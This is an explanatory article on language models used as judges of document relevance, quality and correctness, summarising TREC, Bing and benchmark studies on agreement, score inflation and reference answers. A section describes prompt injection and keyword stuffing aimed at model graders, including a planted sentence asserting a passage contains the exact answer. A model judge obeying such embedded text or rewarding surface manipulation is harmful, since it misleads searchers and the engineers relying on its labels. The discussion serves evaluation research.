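# How well language models judge content quality and resist surface manipulation

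## What does judging the quality of a document involve?

Document quality assessment means deciding how well a text serves its potential readers. Search engines do it to order their results, researchers do it to compare search engines, and companies that build language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) do it to choose which web pages to train on. For decades, human assessors supplied the reference judgments and software imitated them. Language models now do part of the assessors' work as well. Microsoft's search engine Bing has reportedly used them alongside expert human labellers since late 2022 (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Google DeepMind). A *model judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare texts in place of a human assessor.

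How well a model judge does the job depends on what the job is, and the word "quality" hides several different ones. Take a person who types "safe internal temperature for chicken" into a search engine, and four invented passages that might come back:

- "Keep a chicken coop shaded in summer. Check the internal temperature at midday, because hens lay less in the heat."
- "The safe internal temperature for chicken matters more than most cooks think. Undercooked chicken can carry salmonella, so always check before serving."
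- "Chicken is safe to eat once the thickest part reaches 50 °C (122 °F)."
- "Chicken is safe to eat at 74 °C (165 °F)."

The coop passage shares three words with the query but is about something else. The salmonella passage is on topic but doesn't give a temperature. The 50 °C passage gives one that is dangerously low, since the standard American advice is 74 °C. The 74 °C passage is correct, but its writer could have copied the number from a packet without knowing the subject. A writer who knew the subject would say where to put the thermometer, and would know that a somewhat lower temperature kills the same bacteria if held for long enough.

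A judge may have to decide whether a text is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is correct, and whether the text shows expertise. The judge can decide the first two from the query and the text alone. Checking correctness requires knowledge from outside the text, and recognizing expertise requires enough of that knowledge to notice what the text leaves out.

### Grades and comparisons

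Much of the research on model judges uses a *relevance label* from 0 to 3. The scale comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025), a passage gets a 3 if it "is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer". It gets a 2 if it has some answer but the answer is unclear or buried in other material, a 1 if it seems related to the query but does not answer it, and a 0 if it has nothing to do with the query. For yes-or-no measures, TREC counts 2 and 3 as relevant.

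On this scale the coop passage gets a 0, the salmonella passage a 1 and the 74 °C passage a 3. The 50 °C passage is harder to grade. An assessor who knows the right figure might refuse to call 50 °C "the exact answer", but the scale includes no instruction to check, and an assessor who doesn't know the figure would give the passage a 3. Showing more expertise can even lower a passage's grade, because one that surrounds the number with details about thermometer placement and holding times comes close to the description of a 2.

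TREC's guidelines for grading medical web pages (2021) offer a precedent for separating these questions. Human assessors separately recorded how useful a page was, whether it supported the treatment in question, and how credible it was. A page that directly addressed whether yoga helps asthma counted as very useful even if its answer was wrong, because people who search do not recognise misinformation and find it useful. Assessors did not judge correctness. The organisers already had an answer for each question and compared each page's position with it. According to NIST's *Proceedings*, the best search systems were those whose results agreed with an ordering of helpful pages and disagreed with an ordering of harmful ones. A single 0 to 3 label cannot support this scoring, because a helpful page and a harmful one may have the same grade.

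A judge can also compare texts instead of grading them one at a time. Single grades are independent of each other, but a four-step scale cannot separate two pages that both deserve a 3. A comparison can separate them, but it may also separate pages that don't differ in any way that matters. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well and differed only in manner, such as how assertive they sounded. When the models scored each answer alone, from 1 to 7, both answers got the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When the models compared the two answers, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although the prompt allowed ties. The paper also tested pairs of chatbot answers after rewriting the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more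 flattering. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the answers were compared and in 9% when they were scored separately.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found something similar in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The average single scores for two competing answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet both models still picked winners when comparing the answers. Over 50 repeats of each comparison, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. The study used only 29 pairs, which Yagubyan chose to be close, so verdicts would probably be more consistent on pairs with a clearer difference. Neither study includes a model released in 2026. Still, the scoring method is part of the judgment, and results from comparisons do not necessarily apply to single grades.

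### What each system receives

Suppose the salmonella passage is on a real web page. Before anyone reads it, a *retriever* has to select it as a candidate from a large collection of texts. Retrievers are designed more for speed than for understanding. One kind matches the words of the query against the words of the page. Another converts every page in advance into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for pages whose numbers are close to the query's. The salmonella passage should do well with both, since it contains the whole query and stays on the subject.

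A *reranker* then scores each candidate against the query and reorders the list. Balog and colleagues describe this two-stage design as a prominent one in large search systems. The reranker is often a language model, and it may take in one document at a time, two, or a whole list. It reads text, but often not much. According to *Pretrained Language Model based Web Search Ranking* (2023), conventional rerankers at the time received the query, the page's title and a summary, which mainly reflect relevance and reveal little about quality. The paper added other signals of quality, including page length and the number of pictures, videos and advertisements.

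In an *AI search engine*, a language model also writes an answer from the retrieved pages and cites them. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) formalises this as a model that receives the query and all the retrieved documents. The salmonella page now competes directly with the other retrieved pages, and its owner wants it cited early in the answer. In Google's version, the page may not have to match what the user typed. According to Google's guide for website owners, the model sends out several related queries at once, so a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds also triggers searches for herbicides and for removing weeds without chemicals.

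The model judge usually works outside this path. Engineers use its labels to compare versions of a search engine or to train the next ranker. In the basic prompt from *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024), the judge received the query, one passage and the wording of the 0 to 3 scale, and was told to reply with only a number. In another prompt, it had to score how well the passage matched the searcher's likely intent and how trustworthy the web page was, then weigh the two scores to give a final grade. The judge still received only the query and the passage, without the site's name, the author's record or the links that point to the page, so it had to base the trust score on how the passage was written and what it already knew about the subject.

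### Why surface features stand in for quality

A *surface feature* is a property of a text that a writer can change without changing what the text says or whether it is true, such as word choice, length or layout. These features help a scorer because good pages tend to have them. Suppose half the pages on some subject are good, and 80% of the good pages have clear headings, compared with 30% of the poor ones. A page with clear headings then has about a 73% chance of being good, up from 50% for a page picked at random. If the writers of poor pages add headings until 80% of their pages have them too, headings no longer help distinguish good pages from poor ones and the chance falls back to 50%, but a scorer trained on the older pages will still reward headings.

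Wikipedia's editors mark their best articles as "featured", and *A Wikipedia Literature Review* (2011) describes attempts to predict that label from simple counts, readability formulas and article structure. These features were predictive, although the review notes that hardly any researcher would believe an article is good because it is long. *Automatic Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles* (2023) likewise calls images and references decent indicators of quality. Relying on such features may do little harm on Wikipedia, as long as few people write articles to score well with a classifier.

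When writers compete for rank, the indicators of quality in their texts can change. Stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of", are a modest sign of quality because ordinary prose contains many more of them than a list of keywords does. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) compared older and newer versions of real web pages and found that the share of stopwords had fallen. It also fell in controlled competitions, in which students wrote texts of up to 150 words and repeatedly revised them to climb in an unknown ranking. The study had no direct evidence that the owners of the real pages were trying to improve their rank, so the match with the competitions is only suggestive.

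Surface measures are still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the signals recorded for web text, including the share of words in capitals, the share of text inside repeated phrases and the share of stopwords, along with scores from trained quality classifiers.

Human assessors rely on proxies too. TREC told its assessors to judge credibility by looking for an author with qualifications, references to medical publications, a reputable publisher, and well-written, well-organised text. These criteria are sensible, but a writer can imitate nearly all of them without knowing any medicine.

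### The precedent of early web search

Web search ran into this problem in the 1990s, when engines judged pages mostly by their words. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a 2005 Stanford paper by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, explains the standard score with an example. If "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page, its frequency is 0.2. If 4 of the 40 pages in the collection contain the word, its rarity is 40 divided by 4, or 10. The page's score for the query "apple" is 0.2 times 10, or 2. Adding "apple" ten more times raises its frequency to 16 out of 40, or 0.4, which doubles the score to 4 without giving the reader any new information about apples.

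This is *keyword stuffing*, the insertion of a query's words into a text so that it scores higher for that query. Spammers repeated a few terms to rank high for one query, added whole dictionaries to a page to match rare queries, or inserted their terms into articles copied from elsewhere, which hid the repetition from simple filters. They abused the keywords tag, a field in a page's code that visitors never see, so heavily that Google stopped using it for ranking (Google, 2009).

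In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page complained of "junk results" and of search engines that returned pages containing little more than the query. They turned to evidence from outside the page. PageRank, their measure of importance, gives a page a high score when many pages link to it, and a higher one when those pages are themselves important. They thought a personalised form could make deliberate deception nearly impossible. Using links helped a great deal because they were harder to fake than words, but links were still a proxy for quality and could be manipulated. By 2005, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina could list the ways around link-based scores: building networks of pages to link to one target, planting links in blog comments, and buying expired domains for the links that still pointed to them.

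### Editing, manipulation and injection

*Search engine optimisation* (SEO) means changing a page so that a search engine ranks it higher, and some of it is good for everyone. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call it spam when someone tries to boost a page's rank "without improving the true value of a page". By that definition, the same change can be spam on one page and not on another. Adding headings to a long, muddled guide is honest editing because it makes the guide easier to use, but adding them to the salmonella passage would be surface manipulation because it would improve only the score.

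Google's rules take roughly the same approach. The guide to AI search that Google (2026) announced in May recommends clear sections and useful pictures, and tells site owners they don't need to write in any special way for AI systems. Google's spam policies forbid keyword stuffing and hidden text, and also cover attempts to manipulate AI-written answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google clarified this coverage on 15 May without creating new rules.

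Work on *generative engine optimisation* (GEO), which means changing a page so that an AI search engine cites it earlier or more fully, tends to class any rewriting of content as legitimate. Puerto and colleagues use "white-hat" for methods that include making a text sound more authoritative or swapping in less common words. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina would have called the new version spam if the reader learned nothing more from it than from the original. Their test seems better for assessing whether a judge can recognise quality, because it depends on what the reader gets rather than on how respectable the technique looks.

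In *prompt injection*, the writer puts an instruction to the model in the document, such as an order to rank a competitor's product lower. Unlike surface manipulation, which exploits what a scorer has learned to reward, injection exploits the way a language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text. The model may therefore follow an instruction that came from the document. The word-counting search engines of the 1990s were highly vulnerable to keyword stuffing, but injection would not have worked on them because they could not follow instructions.

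Alaofi and colleagues tested stuffing and injection separately on nine models available in mid-2024. For stuffing, they inserted the query or its words at random positions in passages that did not answer it. For injection, they put a sentence before the passage stating that the passage was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. There is good reason to count this sentence as injection, since its only plausible reader is the grader, but it is a borderline case because it gives no order and only repeats the definition of a 3. Most of the larger models resisted this sentence better than they resisted the inserted query words.

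## How closely do model judgments match those of human assessors?

Some of the best evidence for model judges comes from Bing. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with several groups of human labellers at Microsoft. The standard was the ratings of searchers, who were employees, contractors and members of the public. They marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time they searched. These ratings gave about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result, and a labeller was right if it scored the better one higher.

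GPT-4 was more accurate than every human group. It was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, who do small online tasks with little training. Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and the best crowd workers were 19% more accurate. Compared with typical crowd workers, GPT-4 cost a twentieth as much and employees cost eight times as much.

Most studies can show only that a model agrees with an assessor, who may also have misread the query. Microsoft's study suggests that a model can guess what a searcher wanted more accurately than other people can. Outsiders can't repeat the study because the searchers' data and the winning prompt are private. Microsoft had also chosen that prompt because its results agreed with this kind of data.

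### Agreement beyond chance

Public tests usually compare a model's labels with those of TREC's assessors. Counting how often the two agree is misleading when one label is common. If the assessors reject 67 of 100 passages, a judge that rejects everything agrees with them 67% of the time without reading a word. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

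It is 1 when two assessors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Alaofi and colleagues published the rates needed for a worked example. Besides their altered passages, they had their nine models label 4,222 ordinary ones from TREC 2021 and 2022. The human assessors had called 33% of these relevant, meaning a 2 or a 3. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 called 53% relevant and was right about 56% of those. Per 100 passages, that gives roughly:

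| | Human: relevant | Human: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: relevant | 30 | 23 | 53 |
| GPT-4: not relevant | 3 | 44 | 47 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

GPT-4 and the assessors agree on 74 of the 100 passages. If GPT-4 had assigned its labels at random, about 17.5 of its 53 "relevant" labels and 31.5 of its 47 other labels would have matched the assessors', for a total of 49. So κ is (0.74 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.49. The published rates are rounded, so the exact value may be nearer 0.47.

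Human assessors agree with each other about as well as models agree with them. In older studies that Alaofi and colleagues used for comparison, κ between trained assessors was 0.41 on one collection and 0.52 on another. For less expert judges, Thomas and colleagues give figures of 0.24 to 0.52 among crowd workers and 0.58 in a controlled lab. All these studies used other documents, so the range is only a rough guide.

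A κ of 0.49 therefore sounds reassuring. But 23 of GPT-4's 53 "relevant" labels were *false positives*, texts that the model judge calls relevant and the human assessor does not. Its rejections were far more reliable, with 44 of 47 correct. Most of the stronger models in the study had the same lopsided pattern with the basic prompt:

| Model | Passages called relevant | "Relevant" labels correct | "Not relevant" labels correct |
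|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 98% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% |

GPT-4o was the exception, calling about as many passages relevant as the humans did. The same arithmetic gives it a κ of about 0.52, barely higher than GPT-4's, but the two models made different errors. Per 100 passages, GPT-4o produced about 10 false positives and missed 11 relevant passages, while GPT-4 produced 23 false positives and missed 3. A worthless page is therefore much more likely to pass as relevant with GPT-4, a difference κ hardly reflects. A prompt that required GPT-4 to explain its label reduced the share of passages it called relevant from 53% to 31%, and 68% of those relevant labels were right.

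### The effect of the prompt

Thomas and colleagues tested 32 versions of the prompt, made by switching five features on and off, on 3,000 documents from a 2004 TREC collection. Agreement with human assessors (κ) ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking GPT-4 to score topic and trustworthiness separately before giving a final grade raised κ by 0.21 on average. Telling it that it was a search quality rater lowered κ by 0.04, and asking it to simulate five raters lowered κ by 0.13.

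They then reworded the best prompt in 42 ways without changing what it asked for. κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 across these versions, with no obvious pattern in which wordings did well. The gains carried over to new documents. In 989 of 1,000 random splits, the wording that did best on one half of the documents beat the original prompt on the other half. A single κ therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, and a team with some trusted human labels can usually improve on its first prompt.

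These values come from a sample that was two-thirds relevant. In the whole collection, the assessors judged fewer than 6% of the documents relevant. A larger share of the model's "relevant" labels would be wrong there, because irrelevant documents make up much more of the collection than of the sample.

*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay et al., 2024) rebuilt Bing's method as an open tool and tested it with GPT-4o on TREC passages from 2019 to 2023. Agreement with the assessors (κ) ranged from 0.31 to 0.37 across the years on the full 0 to 3 scale, and from 0.42 to 0.50 when the labels were reduced to relevant or not. GPT-4o matched about 75% of the assessors' 0s, which mark passages unrelated to the query, but only 50% of their 1s, 30% of their 2s and 45% of their 3s.

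Some of the disagreement is the assessors' fault. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave a 3 to a passage about the colours of Thailand's flag. GPT-4o gave it a 0, which is surely the better label.

### Why rankings survive wrong labels

Search engineers can tolerate many wrong labels, because they mostly want to know which of two systems is better. They score each system's results with the labels and average over many queries. Kendall's τ (tau) compares the resulting order of systems with the order from human labels. It is the share of system pairs that the two orders rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways, so a τ of 0.9 means that the orders agree on 95% of pairs.

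In the UMBRELA tests, τ was between 0.87 and 0.94. For comparison, Thomas and colleagues cite an older study in which labels from different human assessors gave a τ of 0.94. But the human labels in the UMBRELA tests were already public, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them.

TREC's 2024 evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation (systems that retrieve passages and write an answer from them) removed most of that worry by taking fresh queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. On the 27 queries that NIST's assessors labelled entirely by hand, τ between the human ranking of these sets and GPT-4o's was 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the measure. When assessors corrected the model's labels, or skipped the passages it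 had rejected, the resulting rankings were no closer to the fully human ones than GPT-4o's alone.

The individual labels matched less well. Of the passages GPT-4o labelled 3, the assessors gave 263 a 3 and 384 a 2. In a different part of the test, GPT-4o gave a 3 to a list of quiz-like clues describing the Roman general Marius without naming him, and the assessor gave it a 0. No second assessor labelled the same queries, so the study can't show how often two humans would have disagreed.

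Simple arithmetic explains how a ranking can be right when so many labels are wrong. By the rates worked out above, GPT-4 accepts 91% of relevant passages (30 of 33) and 34% of irrelevant ones (23 of 67). Suppose that 60% of the passages from system A are relevant, and 40% of those from system B. GPT-4 would then call this many relevant:

- System A: 0.6 × 91% + 0.4 × 34% = 68%
- System B: 0.4 × 91% + 0.6 × 34% = 57%

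Both systems' scores are too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 11, but system A is still ahead. On average, any judge will rank two systems in the correct order if it accepts relevant passages more often than irrelevant ones and its error rates are the same for both systems.

The number of labels also matters. If the errors are independent, they typically move a score based on 20 passages by about 9 points, nearly enough to hide an 11-point gap. Over 27 queries with 20 passages each, they move it by less than 2 points. The 2024 findings fit this. For the first 20 results, τ was 0.89 over all 27 queries together but averaged only 0.55 when Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the systems on one query at a time.

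The assumption that GPT-4 has the same error rates on both systems can easily fail when writers compete for rank. If system B returned passages written to be wrongly judged relevant, and GPT-4 accepted 60% of B's irrelevant passages instead of 34%, B would score 72% and overtake A.

A judge that grades very poorly can still rank systems fairly well, so a high τ is weak evidence that a judge can grade an individual page. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) gave the UMBRELA prompt to FLAN-T5-large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters. On the 2023 passages, its four-level κ was 0.06, close to chance, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4o. Its τ was 0.87, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4o. On the 2020 data, its τ fell to 0.72.

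Whether model and human labels rank systems similarly also depends on the measure used to score the systems. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the rankings were similar on measures that reward putting relevant results near the top, but not on two measures that only count the relevant results among the first ten.

TREC's 2025 evaluation found the same contrast between rankings and labels with newer models. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes requests several sentences long, with passages graded from 0 to 4 by how many parts of the request they covered. The organisers combined labels from several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main measure, the same two systems came top under the models' labels and the assessors' labels,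 but the assessors' fourth-best system dropped to eighth under the models' labels.

A separate task compared the models' labels directly with the assessors' labels. The best entry used the open model gpt-oss-120b and matched the assessors on 34% of passages, with a κ of 0.21. GPT-5 reached a κ of 0.10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.15. Another entry matched on 32% of passages but had a κ of only 0.01, roughly what a judge would get by giving nearly every passage the most common label. This grading task is harder than TREC's usual one, and the overview does not report agreement between two human assessors for comparison.

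### Overrating and confidence

In these tests, the models' errors are mostly scores that are too high. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B. On TREC passages from 2019 and 2020, the models scored above the human label in 45% to 67% of cases and below it in 5% to 12%. Their κ on the 0 to 3 scale was between 0.09 and 0.24. Most of the inflation was mild. The models often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2, but seldom a 3. Query words in a passage may account for some of the inflation, and both this study and Alaofi's tested this by inserting text.

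If a model were less confident when it was wrong, people could review the cases it was unsure about. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the label it chose. On the 2019 passages, Gemma's confidence averaged 0.987 when it correctly labeled a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so incorrectly. The largest gap was Llama's on the 2020 passages, where confidence averaged 0.91 for correct labels and 0.87 for incorrect ones. These differences are too small to be much help in finding mistakes.

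The models also compared pairs of passages with different human grades. Each model saw every pair in both orders and chose the better passage each time. It picked the passage with the lower human grade both times in 4% to 10% of pairs. In 24% to 45% of pairs, it changed its choice when the order changed, which the paper counts as a tie. (The 24% looks like a misprint for 30%, since that model's results otherwise add up to only 94%.) Excluding ties, the models chose the passage with the higher human grade in 85% to 93% of pairs.

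These models seldom firmly preferred the worse passage, but they often failed to tell the two apart. Even when one passage had the top grade and the other was irrelevant, nearly a third of pairs ended in a tie. In about three-quarters of all ties, the model was more than 95% confident in both of its contradictory answers. Tripathi and colleagues found that models seldom declare a tie even when allowed to, so such contradictions can go unnoticed unless someone repeats the comparison with the passages in the other order. The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may well do better.

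### Newer models

There seem to be no published figures for how well the leading models of 2026 agree with TREC's relevance labels. *NormasTCU* (2026) is a close substitute, testing gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek 3.2 and others on relevance labels for a collection in Brazilian Portuguese. It measured agreement with a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement was 0.55 to 0.73 between human assessors, mostly 0.41 to 0.60 between a model and a human, and 0.63 to 0.91 between models. Using a second model to check the first may therefore confirm the first one's mistakes.

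Models released in 2026 have done well on some related tasks. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded other models' answers on a three-way scale and reached a κ of 0.82 to 0.88 with human annotators. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 graded answers to geographic questions and reached 0.69 with a human annotator.

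Newer models don't match human judgments much better when the task itself is unclear. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports an astronomy labelling task on which the human annotators' agreement with each other was only κ = 0.17. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each reached 0.21 with the professional annotators, slightly below the much older GPT-4.1 at 0.26, but they reached 0.60 with each other.

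Not all newer models overrate. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had models judge whether AI agents had completed their tasks. GPT-5.4 failed 41% of the attempts that humans had passed, and passed only 4% of those that humans had failed. Qwen 3.5 was more lenient, failing 7% of the attempts that humans had passed and passing 18% of those they had failed. The same model can also overrate on one measure and underrate on another. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), GPT-5.1 rated a set of explanations 0.24 points higher overall than humans did, but 0.19 points lower on correctness. Claude Opus rated them 0.59 points higher overall and 0.52 points higher on correctness. Anyone who relies on a model as a judge therefore has to measure its bias on the task at hand.

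Models also agree more closely with the majority vote of several annotators than with individual annotators, because the vote evens out individual differences. When OpenAI's o3 judged matches between images and captions in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), its κ was 0.65 with the majority of three annotators but 0.57 to 0.61 with each of them separately.

The gap can be far wider when the humans have different expertise. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. Making the model 64 times larger did not close the gap. The crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't random, but the experts' ratings predicted them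 no better than the model's scores did. The two groups apparently had different ideas of a good summary, so a model could not have matched both.

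## Can a model tell whether a document's answer is correct?

Relevance labels cannot show whether a model can tell if an answer is correct, because a document with a wrong answer, such as cooking chicken to only 50 °C, can earn the top grade. To test whether a judge notices errors, researchers need answers that someone has already verified.

A model given only a question and an answer can compare the answer with what it learned in training or work out the answer itself. For example, a current model will almost certainly recall the right temperature for cooking chicken and reject 50 °C. When a model can neither recall nor derive the answer, it can judge by little more than how plausible the text sounds.

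### A fluent answer with one false figure

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) gave several language models this problem. On 1 April 2023, Abigail leases phones for her sales staff for two years. She pays $3,000 up front, then $9,000 at the end of each year. What expense should her accounts show for 2023? The payments total $21,000, or $875 a month, and the lease covers nine months of 2023, so the expense is $7,875.

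Suppose a web page gives this answer instead: "Payments under the lease total $21,000. Because phones are low-value assets, the accounting rules let Abigail spread the cost evenly over the two years. Her expense for 2023 is therefore $10,500." Only the last figure is wrong, because it includes a full year of expense.

Without a reference answer, the judge has to identify that the lease began in April and redo the calculation. If it also halves $21,000, its result matches the page's and wrongly appears to confirm it. The judge's task is easier when it is given the reference answer of $7,875, because it only has to compare the two figures.

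In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), a judge without a reference is prompted to rate how truthful an answer is from 1 to 5, while a judge with a reference is prompted to rate only how consistent the answer is with it. Consistency is much easier to rate correctly, but it measures truth only if the reference is true. If the reference said $10,500, the judge would pass this page and fail a correct one.

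### Questions the judge cannot answer

To measure how much this matters, Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from six models to 160 new finance questions and 40 existing questions in maths and reasoning. Three analysts with finance degrees graded each answer, marking it wrong if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, leaving 1,036.

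Five of the models then graded these answers. Since the judges had also answered the questions themselves, the researchers could separate the questions that each judge got right from those it got wrong. For GPT-4o, agreement with the analysts (κ) was:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.24 |
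| A human-written answer | 0.59 | 0.67 |

GPT-4o was a poor grader on questions it couldn't answer, and using its own answers as references didn't help. With a human-written reference, it graded these questions at least as well as the others, so the main problem was probably its missing knowledge, not that the questions were harder to grade. The analysts had used the same references, which may have inflated GPT-4o's agreement with them a little.

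A good reference can matter more than a better model. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, reached a κ of 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own answers. When GPT-4o's answers had been verified as correct, they worked about as well as the human-written references.

The judges were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it. The gap was largest when they had no reference answer or used one they had written.

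These models are old, and no one seems to have published the same comparison with the leading models of 2026. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found them similarly lenient, tending to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments.

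### Is checking easier than answering?

A judge can plausibly grade an answer it couldn't have produced, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. Few people can solve x³ + x = 130 in their heads, but most can check that x = 5 works, because 125 + 5 = 130. Checking is no easier when the answer has no steps to check. For example, confirming the year a company was founded takes the same knowledge as supplying it. Checking also fails when the judge makes the same mistake as the writer, as in Abigail's case.

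*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could identify the correct answer in 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The questions covered college-level knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so their style gave few clues about which was right. The benchmark included only questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each model judged every pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if its two verdicts conflicted.

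GPT-4o often could not tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. It picked the right answer in 51% of pairs with a simple prompt, and in 57% when the prompt made it answer the question first. It is a little harsh to call this barely better than guessing, as the paper does. The paper puts guessing at 50%, but a judge that guessed afresh each time it saw a pair would contradict itself on half the pairs and score only 25%.

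Overall, models judged about as well as they solved. GPT-4o solved 55% of the problems and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% to 65% on both. But the totals hide opposite results in maths and coding:

| Model | Maths: solved | Maths: judged correctly | Coding: solved | Coding: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% |
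| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% |

Checking was easier than solving for all four models in maths. It was harder in coding, perhaps because a program can look correct and still fail on one unusual input. The comparison is rough because choosing between two answers is a different task from producing one, and the sample was only 56 maths pairs and 42 coding pairs.

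Models seem especially bad at spotting their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% to 45% when Tan and colleagues tested it on new pairs built from its own answers.

Newer models do far better on the same benchmark. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026:

| Judge | Right answer chosen (JudgeBench) | Agreement with human preferences (MT-Bench) |
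|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 65% | 81% |

GPT-4o's score is higher here than in the original study, partly because Norman and colleagues counted a single verdict on each pair instead of requiring the same verdict in both orders. The second column comes from a test of which chatbot answer people prefer. The judges score almost the same on it, so a team that validates its judge on human preferences learns little about whether the judge can spot errors.

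The JudgeBench results are strong evidence that the best models of 2026 can judge correctness on hard exam-style questions. But such models can also answer most of these questions themselves, and some may have trained on the benchmark, which has been public since 2024. The link between solving and judging suggests that models are now less reliable judges mainly on harder questions and on facts they never learned.

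Modern judges still disagree about facts. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models compared pairs of answers on 87 qualities. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. They agreed only 64% of the time on factual accuracy, where chance would give about 50%. Yet they agreed 89% of the time on which answer had the higher "hallucination rate", which sounds like nearly the same question, so some of the disagreement may come from how the judges understood "accuracy".

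Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, found a case where better models brought little improvement. Six judges, ranging from an open model with 20 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, graded whether an AI agent had called the right software tools for a request. On the hardest requests, without a reference, all six scored between 77% and 82%. The researchers had made requests harder by wording them more vaguely while keeping the expected answer the same. The scores may therefore have been limited partly by the requests, which no longer contained enough information to identify that answer. A three-word web query can also be too vague to identify the right answer.

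### Wrong and incomplete references

Different judges can produce nearly the same results when the prompt includes a verified answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same answers to a graduate economics exam, and both were given the correct answer and a worked solution. An irrelevant detail in a question lowered the accuracy of the models taking the exam by 15.0 points according to Grok's grades and 15.2 according to Gemini's.

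Reference answers are often wrong, though. MT-Bench uses answers written by GPT-4 as references for its maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but GPT-4 made a sign error, got 0 and said the points did not form a triangle. A judge that relied on this reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

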